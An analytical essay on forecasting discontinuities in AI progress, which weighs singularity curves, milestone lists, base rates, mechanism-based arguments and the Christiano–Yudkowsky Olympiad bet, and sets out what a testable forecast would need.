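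Korotayev, in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that biased perception can create a curve of this shape but argues that real acceleration is the main cause. Some independent evidence supports him. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population had followed the same type of formula, and population estimates do not depend on which events a historian remembers. Their formula predicted a singularity on 13 November 2026, but population growth stopped following the curve in the 1970s. A rounded version of the formula gives 215 billion people for 2026, while the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

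In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis concedes that forgetting could by itself explain the pattern, but replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. He adds that his forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for important ones to have been forgotten. This reduces the bias but leaves very little data, since six dates provide only five gaps and his curve has three adjustable constants. His method may also create part of the pattern, because he groups 128 events into time bins that widen geometrically into the past.

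Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses the same data to argue that change is about to slow down. He assumes that all 14 milestones since the domestication of fire are equally important, and that each one's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next. The complexity a milestone added is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it. He expects the next milestone in about 2050, 27 years after AI in 2023. The gap between the Internet and AI was 28 years, so his curve adds little to the assumption that the next gap will be about as long as the last.

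Forecasts from such curves differ on both the date and the direction of change. The last row comes from an interview in Technology Networks' *Have technological advances peaked*.

| Forecaster | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2045 | Progress becomes extraordinarily fast |
| Schmidhuber | About 2040 | The gaps between revolutions shrink to nothing |
| Korotayev | 2027 or 2029 | Acceleration ends and a long slowdown begins |
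| Modis | The present | The gaps begin to lengthen |
| Researcher interviewed by Technology Networks | 2018, then about 2106 | Acceleration ends, resumes in 2030 and ends again |

Events since 2000 provide a partial test. Under Korotayev's formula, the wait for each milestone is about half the time left before the singularity. The Internet milestone came in 1995, with 34 years left, so the next ones should have arrived in about 2012, 2020 and late 2024. Modis's updated list has only one since then, AI in 2023. Modis also notes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. These misses are evidence against endless acceleration, but not against Korotayev's view, because he expected the curve to fail near its singularity.

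Modis's own curve also missed the date. It put the next milestone in about 2033, but he now counts AI as that milestone and says it arrived ten years early. Someone else could count smartphones or deep learning as separate milestones and so preserve the exponential trend. Nobody can test a milestone forecast properly without deciding beforehand what will count as a milestone.

The economist Robin Hanson avoids some of these problems by using world economic output. He divides economic history into growth modes, chiefly foraging, farming and industry. Output doubles at a fairly steady rate within each mode, and each new mode has been much faster than the last. If that continues, the economy would double far faster in a fourth mode than it does now. Output is a better measure than a list of events, although the figures for early periods are rough. But three modes provide only two transitions,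 too few to show how long a mode usually lasts or how much the increase in speed varies. Economic growth can also speed up without a jump in ability or a change of architecture.

### A forecast based on shrinking intervals

Milestone forecasts can also contain arithmetic errors. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the successor to the transformer era may arrive sooner than past intervals would suggest. As evidence, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski state that GPT-3 (2020) and o1 (2024) were less than half as far apart as AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017). By the paper's own dates, GPT-3 and o1 were four years and three months apart, which is about 85% of the roughly five years between AlexNet and the transformer.

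The comparison would be doubtful even with the right figures. AlexNet and the transformer began eras, while GPT-3 and o1 began shorter epochs, with ChatGPT's epoch between them. The four completed eras lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years. The present era began in 2017 and has already lasted nearly twice as long as the previous one.

The epochs have become shorter. They began in June 2017, June 2020, November 2022 and September 2024, at intervals of 36, 29 and 22 months. If each interval is seven months shorter than the last, the next three epochs would begin in December 2025, August 2026 and September 2026, and the interval after that would have a negative length. If each interval is instead 22% shorter than the last, infinitely many epochs would begin before about March 2031. Neither result makes sense, and three intervals are too few to show which pattern is right.

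### What three sudden cases can show

Suppose a forecaster knows of three past transitions, all of them sudden, and wants the chance that the next will be sudden too. One common approach begins by treating every possible long-run share of sudden transitions, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After *s* sudden cases out of *n*, the chance for the next is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With three out of three, this gives 4/5, or 80%.

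The same three sudden cases support a forecast of 80% or 31%, depending on how much weight the forecaster gives to the record of technology in general. Someone who takes Sempere's 10% seriously might treat it as equivalent to ten earlier cases, one of them sudden. Adding the three would make four sudden cases out of 13, or 31%.

The forecast also depends on how the three cases were selected. If a historian chose them because they were sudden, all three would be sudden whatever the true share of sudden transitions, so they should not change the forecast. A milder bias can weaken the evidence nearly as much. Suppose that only 10% of transitions are sudden, but historians are ten times as likely to write about a sudden one as about any other. About 53% of the transitions in their books will then be sudden, and the chance that three taken at random are all sudden is 15%, instead of 0.1% without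 the bias. Observer selection can distort the record further.

### From the past to AI

Even a well-founded 80% would apply only to transitions of the kind already observed. Let *r* be the probability that the pattern carries over to AI, *h* the chance of a jump if it does, and *b* the chance of a jump if it does not. The forecast is

r × h + (1 − r) × b

If *r* is 20%, *h* is 80% and *b* is 10%, the result is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%.

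| Chance that the pattern carries over | Chance of a jump if it does | Chance of a jump if it does not | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

When *r* is 20%, raising *b* by ten points adds eight points to the forecast, while raising *h* by ten points adds only two. Someone who doubts the analogy with brains should therefore spend more effort studying the record of AI and other technologies than refining the biological figure.

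All these figures are conditional on a transition taking place. A forecast for the next ten years also has to account for the chance that a new architecture arrives in that time. If that chance is 50%, the 24% becomes 12%. The base rate also has to be for a single transition, whereas Sempere's 10% covers the whole life of a technology.

### Forecasting from a mechanism

A forecaster who understands why a jump happens may not need many past cases. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed it about four times as fast. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' plane could already match the average speed of the record-breaking liners of 1909. Those gains didn't affect the crossing record until a plane could fly roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so they all showed up in the record at once.

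Missiles followed the same course in the 1950s. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane. Grace argues that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast a jump once a rocket had enough range.

AI researchers could look for a similar pattern in scaling laws. Suppose a new architecture needs ten times as much compute as the transformer at today's experimental scale, but its relative efficiency improves 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, about the rate at which the transformer gained on the LSTM. The new architecture would catch up after a roughly 430-fold increase in compute. If the compute used in experiments grew 4.1-fold a year, that would take a little over four years, and researchers could check the forecast each year.

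If developers could switch to a new architecture as soon as it matched the old one, progress would speed up from then on but would not jump. Planes caused a jump because they were already far ahead by the time they had the range to compete. A new architecture could do the same if a problem such as unstable training or unsuitable chips prevented its use at full scale until someone solved it. AI Impacts argues similarly that if adding hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly.

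Applying a mechanism from brains to AI requires more assumptions. Byrnes distinguishes the outer process that searches for a design from the inner process by which the finished design learns. Natural selection does the searching for brains, and researchers do it for AI systems. A claim about one process may not hold for the other, and a forecast also requires the results for brains and AI to be comparable.

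| What should be similar | In animals | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the search works | Small inherited changes, with no foresight | Planned changes, copying and fresh starts |
| What the search favours | Survival and reproduction | Test scores and usefulness |
| What limits a design | Energy, space and slow nerve signals | The cost of chips, memory and data |
| The order of abilities | Movement long before language | Fluent language before skilled movement |
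| The result of interest | Traits that descendants could evolve | Measured ability or economic output |

How much each difference matters depends on the claim. Barron and colleagues' idea that saving resources can open new possibilities requires only a search that favours designs that use fewer resources, as AI development does. The idea could apply to AI even if AI gained abilities in a different order from animals. A forecast that the next architecture will cause a jump requires much more, including evidence that the new possibilities will show up in measured ability almost immediately. The brain theory doesn't provide this evidence, because it leaves open how long a lineage takes to use its new potential.

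A weak analogy can still be useful for planning. If a precaution costs $1 million and would save $10 million if a jump occurred, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a jump is above 10%, so a planner does not have to believe that a jump is likely. If the analogy with human evolution raises the planner's estimate from 8% to 12%, the precaution becomes worth taking. Someone who thinks the analogy is too vague to give a number can still treat it as a reason to prepare for a wider range of outcomes.

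However, the range should widen in both directions, to allow for a long plateau as well as a jump. The biological record also contains very long periods in which no new architecture appeared, and most animals today have simple nervous systems.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress would differ. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%.

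In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16% and Christiano's exactly 8%, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or 52%. Moving from even odds to above 95% would take five independent results as favourable as this one.

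The result is even weaker evidence about jumps. The bet concerned when AI would reach a certain level, so steady progress faster than Christiano expected would also have won it for Yudkowsky. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024, so the final step was not large. Both men also thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, or at least neither predicted it. The bet was still more informative than most of their debate, because they fixed the test, the threshold and the date in advance.

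### What a usable forecast would include

A forecast about transitions also has to name the change of architecture and include a way to distinguish its effect from that of better data or more compute. For example, someone could forecast that before the end of 2028 a language model without any full-attention layers will score at least 15 points above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 15 points is about one year of progress at the rate since April 2024. The forecaster would have to fit the trend to models released before the forecast and give a probability, which others could compare with the result.

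The second part of the forecast would predict the score of a transformer trained with the same data and compute as the new model. If the new model beat the trend by 15 points and the transformer scored at least 10 points below the new model, architecture would be the likely cause. If both beat the trend by similar amounts, the forecaster would have been right about the jump but wrong about its cause. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their best models, so the forecast might have to cover only open-weight models or depend on an evaluator with access to a company's internal results.

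Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski go part of the way towards this by listing signs that would mark the next epoch, such as AI systems that rewrite their own architectures and training procedures, and by suggesting that it might begin between 2026 and 2030. But they don't specify how much self-modification would count or give a probability. If AI systems redesign a few layers of their successors in 2028 while people make the other decisions, supporters and critics of the forecast could both claim to have been right.
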